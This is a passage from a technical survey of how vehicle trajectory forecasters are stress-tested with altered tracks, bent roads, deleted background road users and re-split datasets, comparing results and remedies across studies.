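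The effect of a map is less clear. Zhang and colleagues recommend maps because, they argue, maps make a forecaster less sensitive to altered positions. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ was more accurate with a map both before and after the alteration, but its error rose more with the map (4.1 m) than without it (3.4 m). Cao and colleagues found that error rose slightly less with a map (1.3 m) than without one (1.5 m).

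These results are historical, and there is less evidence on newer forecasters. In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (2023), Jiao, Liu and colleagues attacked LaneGCN, which represents the map as a network of lanes, and raised its average displacement error (ADE) from 1.32 m to 5.17 m. A 2025 retest of the search method used Trajectron++ again. *DTP-Attack* (2026) covers several forecasters and datasets and reports stronger effects than earlier black-box methods. Its search uses only whether a forecast has failed, not by how much. None of these results gives a reliable estimate of how much such attacks would affect the forecasters in cars today.

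### The same method as a source of deceptive scenes

Guo and colleagues adopted the search to produce deceptive scenes for their tests of GRIP++ and FQA, using 2,500 scenes from each of the same three datasets.

Guo and colleagues describe their version as altering a single frame of the vehicle's history. In Zhang and colleagues' original method, "single-frame" means that the search tries to spoil one forecast, and every position in the history may move. If Guo and colleagues ran the published code unchanged, they altered whole histories. The difference matters because offsets in opposite directions reinforce each other. For the constant-velocity forecaster with ApolloScape's settings, moving the last position by 20 cm causes a final error of 1.4 m. Also moving the position before it by 20 cm the other way raises the error to 2.6 m.

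The April 2025 version of their paper gives these errors, in metres, before and after the alteration. RMSE, the root mean squared error, gives more weight to large errors than ADE does.

| Dataset | Measure | GRIP++ | FQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape | ADE | 1.68 → 4.15 | 1.87 → 4.95 |
| ApolloScape | FDE | 2.11 → 8.73 | 2.91 → 9.53 |
| ApolloScape | RMSE | 6.16 → 6.26 | 6.96 → 6.53 |
| NGSIM | ADE | 4.35 → 7.89 | 4.63 → 8.69 |
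| NGSIM | FDE | 7.50 → 14.82 | 7.88 → 15.62 |
| NGSIM | RMSE | 1.23 → 3.36 | 1.63 → 4.16 |
| nuScenes | ADE | 5.82 → 8.16 | 6.62 → 8.96 |
| nuScenes | FDE | 5.03 → 8.78 | 5.83 → 9.58 |
| nuScenes | RMSE | 5.74 → 5.33 | 6.54 → 6.13 |

The paper states that ADE rose by 148.8% on average and FDE by 176.2%, but the rises in its table average 93% and 146%. It also claims that the alterations consistently made forecasts worse, although RMSE fell in three of the six combinations of forecaster and dataset.

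Under the paper's definitions, RMSE cannot be smaller than ADE for the same forecasts, yet it is smaller in eight of the 12 comparisons. Also, 13 of the 18 FQA values exceed the corresponding GRIP++ value by exactly 0.80 m, which is very unlikely to happen in separate experiments on two different networks. The paper does not explain this pattern, but one possible cause is a mistake in compiling the table.

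The direction of the effect is still credible, since ADE and FDE rise for both forecasters on every dataset, as they did when Zhang and colleagues tested the same forecasters and datasets. The sizes of these increases are unreliable, so the 148.8% figure should not be quoted as a measure of how much a deceptive scene degrades a forecast.

### Keeping the altered car drivable

A track can satisfy limits on its positions and still be impossible to drive. Cao and colleagues avoid this in AdvDO by altering what the driver does instead of where the car is. Their method describes a car by its position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$ and speed $v$. The driver controls its acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$ of its path. After a short time $\Delta t$, the new values, marked with a prime, are

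$$v' = v + a\,\Delta t,\qquad \theta' = \theta + \kappa v\,\Delta t,\qquad (x',y') = (x,y) + v\,\Delta t\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta).$$

Positions recorded twice a second are too sparse to calculate the controls $a$ and $\kappa$ from, so the method first reconstructs a denser track through those positions that a real car could drive. It then adjusts $a$ and $\kappa$ to increase the forecast error, with penalties for coming close to other vehicles, straying more than about 1 m from the original track, or exceeding a vehicle's physical limits.

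AdvDO raised average displacement error (ADE) by 70% to 85% for AgentFormer and Trajectron++, each tested with and without a map. When Cao and colleagues weighted the errors by how much they would affect the ego vehicle's plan, the increase was 40% to 53%, so part of the added error mattered little for planning.

The earlier search had almost no effect on the same forecasters once it had to keep the altered path within real vehicle limits. AdvDO's results show that the search was weak and that the forecasters were not robust. The search's scaling step probably explains why it had so little effect. If one frame breaks a limit, the search shrinks the offsets in every frame, which leaves little of the alteration.

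Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues compared the approaches in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025). They altered recordings of 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator, and had Trajectron++ forecast the next 1.2 seconds. The recordings had ten positions a second, and no position could move by more than 0.9 m.

| What the method alters | ADE (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
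|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| Positions, with a limit on offsets only | 4.045 | 53.4 |
| Positions, with the 2022 search and its limits | 3.073 | 49.4 |
| Acceleration and curvature | 1.030 | 1.7 |
| Acceleration and curvature, with a constrained future | 0.250 | 0.9 |

An acceleration of 49 m/s² is about five times that of gravity, so no car could have driven the tracks that the 2022 search produced here. The test put that method at a disadvantage because it takes its limits from the data, and the simulator recordings included several collisions with extreme accelerations, which loosened the limits. The frames are also close together, and even a 20 cm jump within a tenth of a second requires about 20 m/s². Schumann and colleagues conclude that much of the error in such tests comes from impossible inputs. On drivable tracks, the error was still more than twice its normal value,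 but only 25 cm.

In simulation, Cao and colleagues had two planners act on forecasts made from altered tracks. A simple rule-based planner collided in 26 of 150 scenes when it followed a fixed six-second plan, and in 12 when it replanned every half second. They give no collision count for the unaltered scenes, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the altered tracks caused.

### When the recorded future no longer fits

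Displacement error measures how far a forecast is from the path the vehicle actually took, but the vehicle took that path after its original history, not the altered one. Suppose a car drives along the middle of its lane, and the altered history ends 1 m to the left with the car heading further left. A forecast that the car will continue to the left is reasonable given the altered history, but the test counts its whole distance from the original path as error.

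AdvDO's results suggest how large this effect might be. When Cao and colleagues kept the vehicle's final state fixed, so that the recorded future could still follow naturally, the rise in ADE was 55% to 79% smaller, depending on the forecaster. Forecasters rely heavily on the final state, so not all of that difference is an artefact.

Schumann and colleagues address this problem by altering the future along with the history. The car must be able to drive from the altered history into the altered future while staying within 0.9 m of its original path, so it can still complete its turn. With this constraint, the error fell from 1.03 m to 0.25 m, as shown in the last row of the table above. Nobody can know what the driver would have done after the altered history, but the constraint at least excludes cases where the original manoeuvre had become impossible.

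Their paper also includes an attack that standard error measures miss. It searches for a future in which the turning car hits the ego vehicle, while altering the history so little that the forecast stays almost the same. About 72% of the altered futures ended in a collision, yet the ADE, measured against the original future, was 0.12 m, the same as for normal scenes. The histories moved by at most about 7 cm, so no forecaster could be expected to predict which turn would follow. This is more like the case of the car waiting in a side road, where the same scene can lead to different behaviour, than a forecaster misreading its input.

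### Errors that sensors really make

A track can also be wrong when the vehicle moves normally, because the forecaster receives the perception module's estimate of the vehicle's position. Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, argue that tests should reproduce the perception module's real errors. They object that researchers often add random noise without justifying its size. If the noise differs from those errors, the measured drop in accuracy will not match the drop on the road, and a remedy developed using that noise may not work there.

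Researchers simulated three problems they had seen when running forecasters in a vehicle: missing road information, late detection and noisy positions. If a cyclist emerges from behind a lorry, for example, late detection leaves the forecaster with only a short record of the cyclist's path. The researchers tested MotionCNN and MultiPath++, which both use information about the surroundings, as well as a simpler neural network and a constant-velocity model.

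Errors rose by up to 1,444.8%. That is the largest rise the researchers found for any combination of forecaster, problem and error measure, so it can't be compared with the averages from the search methods. Forecasts sometimes improved when the inputs got worse. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not learned how the elements of a scene relate to one another, since a forecaster that used the road information properly should not improve when that information is removed.

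Such tests have an advantage over a search, which doesn't show how often the tracks it finds occur in traffic. Engineers can measure how often a car detects others late or loses its map, and could then estimate how much each problem contributes to forecast errors on the road.

### How often the worst case occurs

The main objection to the search methods is that the tracks they find may almost never occur. A simple calculation supports this, using a forecaster that fits a straight line to the six positions of an ApolloScape history and extends it for three seconds. If each position may move sideways by up to 20 cm, the worst combination of offsets shifts the end of the forecast by 0.87 m. Independent random offsets within the same limit typically shift it by 0.24 m, and the shift comes within 10% of the worst case about once in 80,000 scenes.

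Real disturbances are rarely independent from one frame to the next. In this example, the worst combination has the first three positions 20 cm to one side and the last three 20 cm to the other. A car that drifts steadily across its lane by 40 cm produces a similar pattern, and its forecast ends 0.68 m from the original line, 78% of the worst case. Random sensor noise would almost never cause an error that large, but a driver avoiding a pothole might cause one on any trip. The frequency of near-worst cases therefore depends on how real vehicles move, which the search doesn't measure.

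Zhang and colleagues argue that their altered tracks can occur naturally with reasonable probability, because a small fraction of normal tracks also change acceleration often. When they flagged every track whose acceleration varied more than a set amount, they caught 88% of the altered tracks but also flagged 27% of the normal ones. Many normal tracks are therefore about as uneven as the altered ones, though they may not contain the pattern that misleads a forecaster.

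The best reply to the objection is that a search shows what a forecaster depends on, even if the track it finds is rare. For example, removing all other traffic made no difference, which suggests that these forecasters mostly extended the vehicle's own track. This could also cause errors in common situations, such as when a car is about to brake for a queue.

The evidence that different forecasters share the same weaknesses is less convincing. About 90% of the tracks that Zhang and colleagues built to mislead one forecaster also raised another's error. Some of this overlap is inevitable, because moving a car's last position will shift almost any forecast away from the recorded future.

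How often a track occurs in normal traffic matters less for security, because an attacker can choose the worst one on purpose. But nobody chooses the track in a deceptive scene caused by debris or an unfamiliar junction, so frequency still matters there. The 150% rise found by searching for the worst track is therefore not an estimate of the rise in such scenes.

### Remedies and their cost on normal scenes

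Researchers have tried three main remedies. *Data augmentation* adds randomly altered tracks to the training data. *Smoothing* averages neighbouring positions to remove small jumps. *Adversarial training* repeatedly finds tracks that currently mislead the forecaster and trains it on them. Zhang and colleagues tested augmentation and smoothing on their three forecasters with ApolloScape, and Cao and colleagues tested adversarial training on AgentFormer with nuScenes.

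| Remedy | Altered scenes | Normal scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and smoothing during training | Error falls 26% | Error rises 11% |
| Smoothing every track in use | Error falls 13% | Error rises 28% |
| Smoothing only the tracks that a rule flags | Error falls 12% | Error rises 6% |
| Adversarial training with the 2022 search | Misses fall from 44.0% to 42.2% | Misses rise from 28.2% to 37.8% |
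| Adversarial training with AdvDO | Misses fall from 44.0% to 36.4% | Misses rise from 28.2% to 35.1% |

Every remedy in the table makes normal forecasts worse. Smoothing does so because it also removes real movements and because smoothed tracks differ from the unsmoothed ones the forecaster was trained on. Adversarial training worked much better with AdvDO's tracks than with those from the earlier search. Cao and colleagues suggest that the earlier tracks were less useful for training because they were unrealistic.

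The value of such a remedy depends on how common the difficult scenes are. Adversarial training with AdvDO's tracks lowers the miss rate by 7.6 percentage points on altered scenes and raises it by 6.9 points on normal ones. It lowers the overall miss rate only if more than $6.9/(6.9+7.6)$, or about 48%, of all scenes resemble the altered ones. The share in real traffic is surely far lower. Because the miss rate counts all misses equally, a developer might still use adversarial training if the misses it prevented were much more dangerous than the ones it added.

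Jiao and colleagues tried to reduce the drawbacks of adversarial training and make it more general. Their network separates a vehicle's behaviour into a sideways part (straight on, left or right), a lengthwise part based on the time gap to the vehicle ahead, and a remainder. This is meant to confine the effect of an altered track to one part. They report that the method reduced the effect of attacks by up to 73% and also helped against types of attack absent from training, where adversarial training is known to be weak.

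Training on simulated sensor problems has a similar limitation. In tests by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, it cut the largest rise from 1,444.8% to 87.5%, but they warn that it does not guarantee robustness to problems developers did not foresee. Another possible defense is *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to the input many times and combines the resulting forecasts. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) tests it against the drivable tracks of Schumann and colleagues.

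Training on altered tracks can improve forecasts on normal scenes. In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues used AdvDO to generate drivable tracks that deviated forwards, backwards, left or right, without searching for ones that misled the forecaster. Adding these tracks to AgentFormer's training data lowered its ADE on normal scenes from 1.83 m to 1.69 m.

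## Tests that alter the road or remove uninvolved road users

Researchers can also leave a vehicle's track largely as recorded and change its surroundings. Some tests bend the road ahead of the vehicle, and others delete road users who don't affect what it does. Many of these scenes would look routine to a driver. A forecaster that has learned to use the surroundings should predict that the vehicle will follow the bend, and its predictions should change little when uninvolved road users are deleted.

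### How to bend a recorded road

Bahari and colleagues bend a road by moving each point of the map sideways, by an amount that depends on how far ahead it lies. They first turn the scene so that the vehicle sits at the origin and faces along the $x$ axis. A map point $(x, y)$ then moves to

$$(x,\; y + f(x-b)),\qquad f(u)=0 \text{ for } u<0 .$$

With $b = 5$ m, the bend begins 5 m ahead of the vehicle and the road behind it is unchanged. Other vehicles on the bent stretch shift with the road. The function $f$ takes one of three forms.

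- A *single turn* follows the curve $q(u)=\alpha_2 u^{\alpha_3}$ for a distance $\alpha_1$ and then continues in a straight line at the angle it has reached.
- A *double turn* adds an equal turn in the opposite direction, starting a distance $\beta_2$ later.
- A *ripple* winds from side to side, with $f(u)=\gamma_1(1-\cos 2\pi\gamma_2 u)$.

The paper illustrates the single turn with $\alpha_1 = 10$, $\alpha_2 = 0.002$ and $\alpha_3 = 3$. The road moves 2 m to the side over the first 10 m, then runs at 31 degrees to its old direction. A double turn that starts turning back after 10 m ends up parallel to the original road, 6 m away. The ripple in the illustration ($\gamma_1 = 6$, $\gamma_2 = 0.017$) swings 12 m out and back every 59 m. Because the points move only sideways, a lane becomes narrower where it runs at an angle. At 31 degrees, a 3.5 m lane shrinks to 3.0 m, which makes it slightly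 easier for a forecast to leave the road.

A car can't take a tight bend at any speed. With tyre friction $\mu$, gravity $g$ and a bend of radius $R$, the highest possible speed is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}.$$

Bahari and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.7 and use the smallest radius on the altered road. If the recorded vehicle was faster than $v_{\max}$, they slow its track down. The illustrated ripple has a smallest radius of about 15 m, so the limit is 10 m/s (36 km/h). A car at this limit has a sideways acceleration of 6.9 m/s², compared with 5 m/s² for the emergency swerve in the earlier example. The rule therefore allows some driving that few people would call ordinary, although it excludes impossible driving.

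### How often forecasts leave the road

A forecast fails the test if at least one of its points lies outside the drivable area. The test doesn't compare the forecast with a recorded future, so it avoids a weakness of tests that shift a vehicle's track, in which the recorded future may no longer fit the altered history.

Bahari and colleagues tested LaneGCN, WIMP and DATF, three forecasters trained on Argoverse, whose recordings cover 290 km of lanes in Pittsburgh and Miami. WIMP learns which parts of the road and which vehicles to attend to, and DATF's training includes a term that encourages forecasts that stay on the road. For each scene, a program tried 60 bends in the road and kept the one that put the largest share of forecast points off the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the forecast left the road.

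| Forecaster | Recorded road | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Rule-based lane following | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecasters almost never predicted off-road paths on the recorded roads. Bahari and colleagues found that over 90% of the few failures there came from errors in the dataset's map of the drivable area. A benchmark that measures off-road forecasts only on recorded roads would therefore not have revealed the problem.

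LaneGCN assigns a probability to each forecast, so the researchers scored its most probable one. DATF and WIMP do not, so the researchers scored whichever of each model's forecasts was closest to the true path. This should have helped DATF, but it performed worst, even though its training was meant to keep its forecasts on the road.

The 66% figure is a worst case over 60 attempts per scene, so it has the same limits as the searches that shift a vehicle's track. It also depends heavily on how sharp the bends are. The next table shows how often LaneGCN's forecasts left the road at five bend strengths, before and after extra training on bent roads. The radii are for a ripple that repeats every 59 m, as in the illustration.

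| Strength | Smallest radius of such a ripple | LaneGCN | LaneGCN after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 m | 8% | 7% |
| 3 | 29 m | 35% | 21% |
| 5 | 18 m | 49% | 30% |
| 7 | 13 m | 58% | 38% |
| 9 | 10 m | 66% | 46% |

A bend with a radius of 88 m, a gentle curve that a car could take at 80 km/h, rarely caused a failure. A radius of 10 m is closer to a street corner. Drivers turn such corners every day, but they are not usually still driving straight without braking half a second before the turn.

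Rule-based lane following had zero failures, so the failures are still due to the forecasters, and different designs share them. The search chose bends that sent LaneGCN's forecasts off the road, and the same bends did this to WIMP's in 61% of cases and to DATF's in 82%. This overlap is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than it is in tests that shift a vehicle's track, because a bent road doesn't force a forecast to leave it.

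Failure rates were much lower when the researchers changed the road in other ways or defined failure differently. When they merged lanes instead of bending them, LaneGCN's forecasts left the road in 14% of scenes. When they counted forecast collisions with other vehicles as failures, the rate rose only from 0.55% on the recorded roads to 1.68% on the altered ones.

### Real places with similar bends

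To find real places similar to the bent roads, Bahari and colleagues took 20,000 random squares, 200 m on a side, from street maps of each of four areas. They used the part of LaneGCN that processes the map to turn each square into a list of 128 numbers. For a given bent road, they retrieved the ten real squares with the most similar numbers and ran the forecaster on them. One failure was at South Street in New York, where the forecast left the road.

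The researchers say the real roads partly resemble the altered ones. They show both successes and failures but give no failure rate for the real places. Street maps also contain no recorded traffic, so the forecaster had to use a vehicle track from somewhere else. Estimating how often the forecaster fails on such streets would require recordings of cars driving there.

### Retraining and built-in limits

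The extra training in the table consisted of ten more passes through a mixture of recorded and bent scenes. At full strength, it cut the share of scenes with an off-road forecast by 30% and the share of off-road points by 40%. LaneGCN's average and final displacement errors on the recorded scenes stayed at 1.35 m and 2.98 m. The remedies for shifted tracks had mostly made normal forecasts worse, but this training didn't, probably because following the map more closely is also right on a recorded road. The test and training bends came from the same three functions, so the result doesn't show whether LaneGCN would also do better at a roundabout.

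Newer forecasters have the same weakness. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) averages results over different bends instead of keeping the worst. On bent roads, its measure of off-road forecasts rose 2.4-fold for Autobots and 3.3-fold for Wayformer on nuScenes, and 4-fold and 6.1-fold on Argoverse 2. The paper also adds a training penalty for off-road forecasts. For Wayformer on nuScenes, the penalty cut the measure by 42% on the original roads but by only 17% on the bent ones, so much of the improvement did not carry over to unfamiliar road shapes.

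*Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) restricts what the forecaster can output. A program finds the left and right edges of every route the map allows the vehicle to take. The network then chooses a path by taking a weighted average of matching points on the two edges, so the path always lies between them. It separately predicts the vehicle's acceleration along that path. On bent roads, the off-road rate was 1%, compared with 66% for HPTR, the forecaster it was built on. The new forecaster did slightly worse than HPTR on some standard measures but had a lower final displacement error.

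Staying between the road's edges is built into this design, so the 1% doesn't show that the network has learned to anticipate bends. It may still misjudge how much a driver will slow down for one. The design also can't predict that a car will leave the road, and it depends on an accurate map.

Small map errors can mislead forecasters too. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues altered the maps given to four forecasters on nuScenes. Two of the forecasters read the map as an image. The other two read it as a set of lane points, which the researchers moved by up to 1 m. Prediction errors rose by 29% to 110% on average, depending on the forecaster and the measure. In one scene, a forecaster wrongly predicted that a car keeping its lane was about to change lanes.

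These were again worst cases found by a search. An out-of-date map would more likely have a whole lane in the wrong place than many points displaced in different directions. Simple filters helped against these irregular changes. Removing details smaller than three pixels brought the image-based forecasters' errors back to within about 5% of normal. Smoothing the lanes helped the other forecasters less, reducing the effect of the altered maps by about a quarter, according to Zheng and colleagues.

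### Deciding which road users matter

The second kind of test deletes background agents, the road users left unmarked in the CausalAgents benchmark. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues built this benchmark from the validation set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (*Causal Agents*, 2022).

Annotators watched 20-second recordings in a 3D viewer and marked the relevant road users, including those who might act but don't, such as a pedestrian who could step into the road. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if any one of the five annotators marked it, because they wanted to be confident that the unmarked ones were irrelevant. Even so, annotators marked only 13% of the road users in an average scene. Those they marked were 28 m from the ego vehicle on average, compared with 49 m for all road users.

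The labels cover only influence on the ego vehicle, so the forecasters in this test predict the ego vehicle's path. The same networks can forecast other vehicles, but there are no labels for which road users influence those vehicles. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about forecasts of surrounding traffic.

Roelofs and colleagues compared four kinds of deletion. The last column gives the average size of the change in minADE over six versions of three forecasters.

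| Deleted road users | Purpose | Change in minADE |
|---|---|---|
| All background agents | Main test | 0.131 m |
| As many background agents as there are marked road users, chosen at random | Controls for the number of deletions | 0.051 m |
| Everyone who moves less than 0.1 m | Requires no labels | 0.089 m |
| All marked road users | Checks that forecasts respond to relevant traffic | 0.145 m |

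Deletions made some forecasts better and others worse, and these changes partly cancel in an ordinary average. The researchers therefore ignore the direction of each change:

$$\mathrm{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{deleted}}-\mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\right| .$$

A second measure compares the forecasts from before and after the deletion with each other, not with the recorded future. It draws each set of six forecast paths on a grid of half-metre squares, then divides the number of squares that both sets cross by the number that at least one set crosses. A value of 1 means that the paths did not visibly change, and 0 means that they share no squares. The measure ignores speed and confidence, so it can't detect a change that only makes the car brake on the same path. On this measure too, deleting all background agents changed the forecasts much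 more than deleting only a few.

### A small average and a long tail

Roelofs and colleagues report a 25% to 38% change in minADE as their main result. This change consists of increases and decreases in error that mostly cancel out, so the net loss of accuracy is much smaller. The next table covers the three forecasters they trained only on the ego vehicle's path, with all background agents deleted.

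| Forecaster | minADE, original | minADE, deleted | Rise | Abs(Δ) | Abs(Δ) as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 5% | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 6% | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 3% | 0.101 m | 25.7% |

For MultiPath++, scenes where the forecast got worse added 0.080 m to the average error, and scenes where it improved subtracted 0.061 m. The forecast improved in 43% of scenes. When the researchers deleted only a few background agents, it improved in 49.6%, about what one would expect if the deletions changed the forecasts at random.

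In most scenes the change was at most 0.1 m, which is unlikely to matter to a planner. In others it was 1 m or more, and it sometimes reached 8 m. The paper doesn't say how many scenes changed by at least 1 m, but its averages set a ceiling. If the size of the change has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, both in metres, the share of scenes in which it reaches 1 m is at most

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+(1-m)^2}.$$

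This gives at most 6% for MultiPath++, 3% for Wayformer and 2% for SceneTransformer. Even 2% would be a lot of scenes for a car that makes a new forecast several times a second.

Deleting the background agents changed some forecasts sharply. In one scene, the ego vehicle turned right, but none of the forecasts included a right turn after the deletions. In another, some forecasts included a right turn in the middle of a straight road. In a third, the forecast speed dropped although the road had become emptier. There were also large improvements. One forecast included the correct path straight ahead only after the deletions, perhaps because the model had previously given too much weight to an irrelevant vehicle in front.

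### More data and random deletions in training

More training data made the forecasts steadier. Roelofs and colleagues trained a version of MultiPath++ that predicts the motion of all road users, once on 10% of the data and once on all of it. With all the data, minADE fell from 1.22 m to 0.90 m and Abs(Δ) fell from 0.448 m to 0.226 m. Abs(Δ) therefore fell from 37% to 25% of the minADE on the original scenes.

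Overtraining, by contrast, made a model more sensitive to deletions as its accuracy on new scenes got worse. This suggests that some of the sensitivity comes from learning chance patterns in the training data, such as the number of cars in a distant car park.

The researchers also deleted road users at random during training, each with a probability of 10%. Applying this only to stationary road users lowered minADE to 0.82 m and Abs(Δ) to 0.183 m. Applying it to all surrounding road users lowered Abs(Δ) less, to 0.209 m, and raised minADE to 0.95 m. The first method worked better, probably because parked cars are less likely to matter.

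Using the human labels to choose which road users to delete brought little extra benefit. In a separate experiment with about 30,000 labelled scenes, it lowered Abs(Δ) from 0.150 m to 0.138 m, or from 38% to 37% of minADE. Deleting parked cars had done at least as well without any labels, although the two experiments used different versions of MultiPath++.

### Whether deletion is a fair test

The test assumes that a good forecast should stay the same when background agents are removed. One reason to doubt this is that the labels omit indirect influence. The researchers did not expect annotators to trace influence through a queue of vehicles, so cars further ahead can be labelled as background. A forecaster that rightly takes those cars into account should change its forecast when they are removed.

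A road user can also be informative without influencing the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car in the next lane are both approaching a red light. The ego vehicle would stop whether or not the other car was there, so annotators leave that car unmarked. But if the forecaster's input doesn't include the state of the light, the other car's braking is good evidence that the ego vehicle will stop too. Deleting the car should then make the forecast less certain. Parked cars can similarly show where the edge of the road is. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that their forecasters relied on road users in this way, because some forecasts broke the rules of the road after the deletions. Such reliance would be a weakness in these forecasters, since they also received a detailed map.

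Removing 87% of the road users may produce scenes that are rare in the training data, and Roelofs and colleagues list this as a possible explanation. In their tests, deleting all background agents changed the forecasts 2.6 times as much as deleting only as many as there were marked agents. This fits the explanation, but it would also happen if each deletion had a small effect of its own. Training with random deletions doesn't show which explanation is right, because scenes that lose a tenth of their road users are still much fuller than scenes that lose 87%.

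An unusual scene is a confounding factor when the test is meant to show that a forecaster relies on irrelevant road users, but it is close to what the researchers want when they are looking for deceptive scenes, because a quiet street looks ordinary to a driver even if such streets are rare in the model's training data. Some emptied scenes would not look ordinary, though. For example, a marked van may have stopped for an unmarked pedestrian, and deleting the pedestrian leaves the van standing in the road for no visible reason. Nobody appears to have checked how often this happens. The same doubts apply to later tests that use the labels, including the BackgroundAgents split that Navarro and colleagues built from them.

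### Newer forecasters and repeated training

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) repeated the deletions with two newer forecasters, MTR and EDA. For both studies, the table gives Abs(Δ) as a percentage of the original minADE.

| Forecaster | Marked road users deleted | Background agents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ (2022 test) | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| SceneTransformer (2022 test) | 27.1 | 26.8 |
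| Wayformer (2022 test) | 31.1 | 25.7 |
| MTR (2026 test) | 61.7 | 12.7 |
| EDA (2026 test) | 72.7 | 17.0 |

In the 2022 test, deleting the few marked road users changed the forecasts only slightly more than deleting everyone else. For MTR and EDA, deleting the marked road users changed the forecasts four to five times as much as deleting everyone else. The newer forecasters seem much better at giving weight to the road users that people consider relevant. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the two studies trained their models differently and the 2026 test used only a fifth of the training data.

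Jost and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a second analysis, which measures the effect of each road user separately. Let $v(S)$ be the forecast error when the model receives only the road users in a set $S$. The *Shapley value* of road user $i$ in a scene with $n$ surrounding road users is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

This is the change in error when $i$ joins the scene, averaged over every order in which the road users could be added. A negative value means $i$ helps the forecast. Many road users had positive values, so the forecasts would have been better without them. For QEANet, a forecaster tested on nuScenes, minADE was 1.12 m with no other road users, 1.05 m with all of them, and 0.96 m with only the helpful ones.

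Part of the last improvement comes from how the method selects road users, because it uses the recorded future to decide which ones were helpful. Even if road users affected the forecasts at random, keeping only those that happened to reduce the error would look like an improvement. The effect was also much smaller on the Waymo data, where MTR's minADE was 0.893 m with no other road users, 0.700 m with all of them and 0.695 m with only the helpful ones. Removing the unhelpful ones therefore reduced the error by only 0.005 m.

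Comparing training runs gives stronger evidence of a problem. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The five models agreed on which road users were helpful about as often as chance would predict, while a single model gave consistent results across repeated runs. If a road user carried reliable information about the target's path, most of the models should have learned to use it. For MTR, road users that annotators had marked were only slightly more likely to be helpful than chance would predict. But these comparisons count only whether a road user helps or harms, so they give a tiny effect the same weight as a large one. This may explain why MTR responds far more to marked road users in the deletion test, even though the labels are almost unrelated to helpfulness here.

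Jost and colleagues object that human labels are subjective and would cost too much to collect for large datasets, so their remedy uses none. During training, it limits how much information about other road users passes through the network, so that the model keeps what is most useful for predicting the target's path. This reduced sensitivity to background agents from 12.7% to 11.6% for MTR and from 17.0% to 14.8% for EDA. Sensitivity to the marked road users also fell, to 58.1% for MTR and 65.6% for EDA, and the models became no better at distinguishing the two groups.

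## Test sets made by re-splitting recorded driving data

Altered scenes leave some doubt about whether they could occur on a real road. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the recordings as they are and changing which ones the forecaster trains on. They choose one kind of scene in an existing dataset, keep every example of it out of training, and test the forecaster on those examples. The test scenes are then real traffic, and they differ from the training data in a known way.

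### The recipe

Navarro and colleagues describe the procedure in *ControlledShifts* with two functions. A *characterisation function* $c$ turns each recorded scene $s$ into a description $c(s)$, which may be a single score or a long list of numbers. A *splitting function* $f$ uses that description to label the scene as seen or unseen. The steps are:

1. Compute $c(s)$ for every scene in the dataset.
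2. If $c(s)$ is a score, label the highest-scoring scenes as unseen. If it is a list of numbers, group similar scenes into clusters and label one or more whole clusters as unseen.
3. Divide the seen scenes at random into a training set and a validation set.
4. Train the forecaster on the training set, then compare its errors on the validation set and on the unseen scenes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a random split of the whole dataset, as a control.

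The simplest version holds out a manoeuvre. For example, *Forecasting the Past* (2026) removes turns and high speeds from the Argoverse training data.

The control shows how much errors differ between two sets of scenes by chance. It doesn't show why they differ more after a deliberate split. The unseen scenes may be unfamiliar to the forecaster, or they may be harder for any forecaster. Let $E_{\text{seen}}(U)$ and $E_{\text{seen}}(S)$ be the errors on unseen and seen scenes of a forecaster trained only on seen ones. Let $E_{\text{all}}(U)$ be the error on the unseen scenes of a forecaster that has trained on every kind of scene, including other examples of the held-out kind. Then

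$$\underbrace{E_{\text{seen}}(U)-E_{\text{seen}}(S)}_{\text{measured gap}}=\underbrace{E_{\text{seen}}(U)-E_{\text{all}}(U)}_{\text{unfamiliarity}}+\underbrace{E_{\text{all}}(U)-E_{\text{seen}}(S)}_{\text{difficulty}} .$$

Suppose a forecaster that has never trained on roundabouts has an error of 3.0 m on them and 2.0 m elsewhere. If a forecaster that has trained on roundabouts still has an error of 2.8 m there, unfamiliarity accounts for only 0.2 m of the 1.0 m gap. The four main studies that re-split driving data this way all report the gap, but none reports $E_{\text{all}}(U)$, which is the 2.8 m in this example, so the error due to unfamiliarity has to be judged from indirect evidence.

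### Clusters of similar roads

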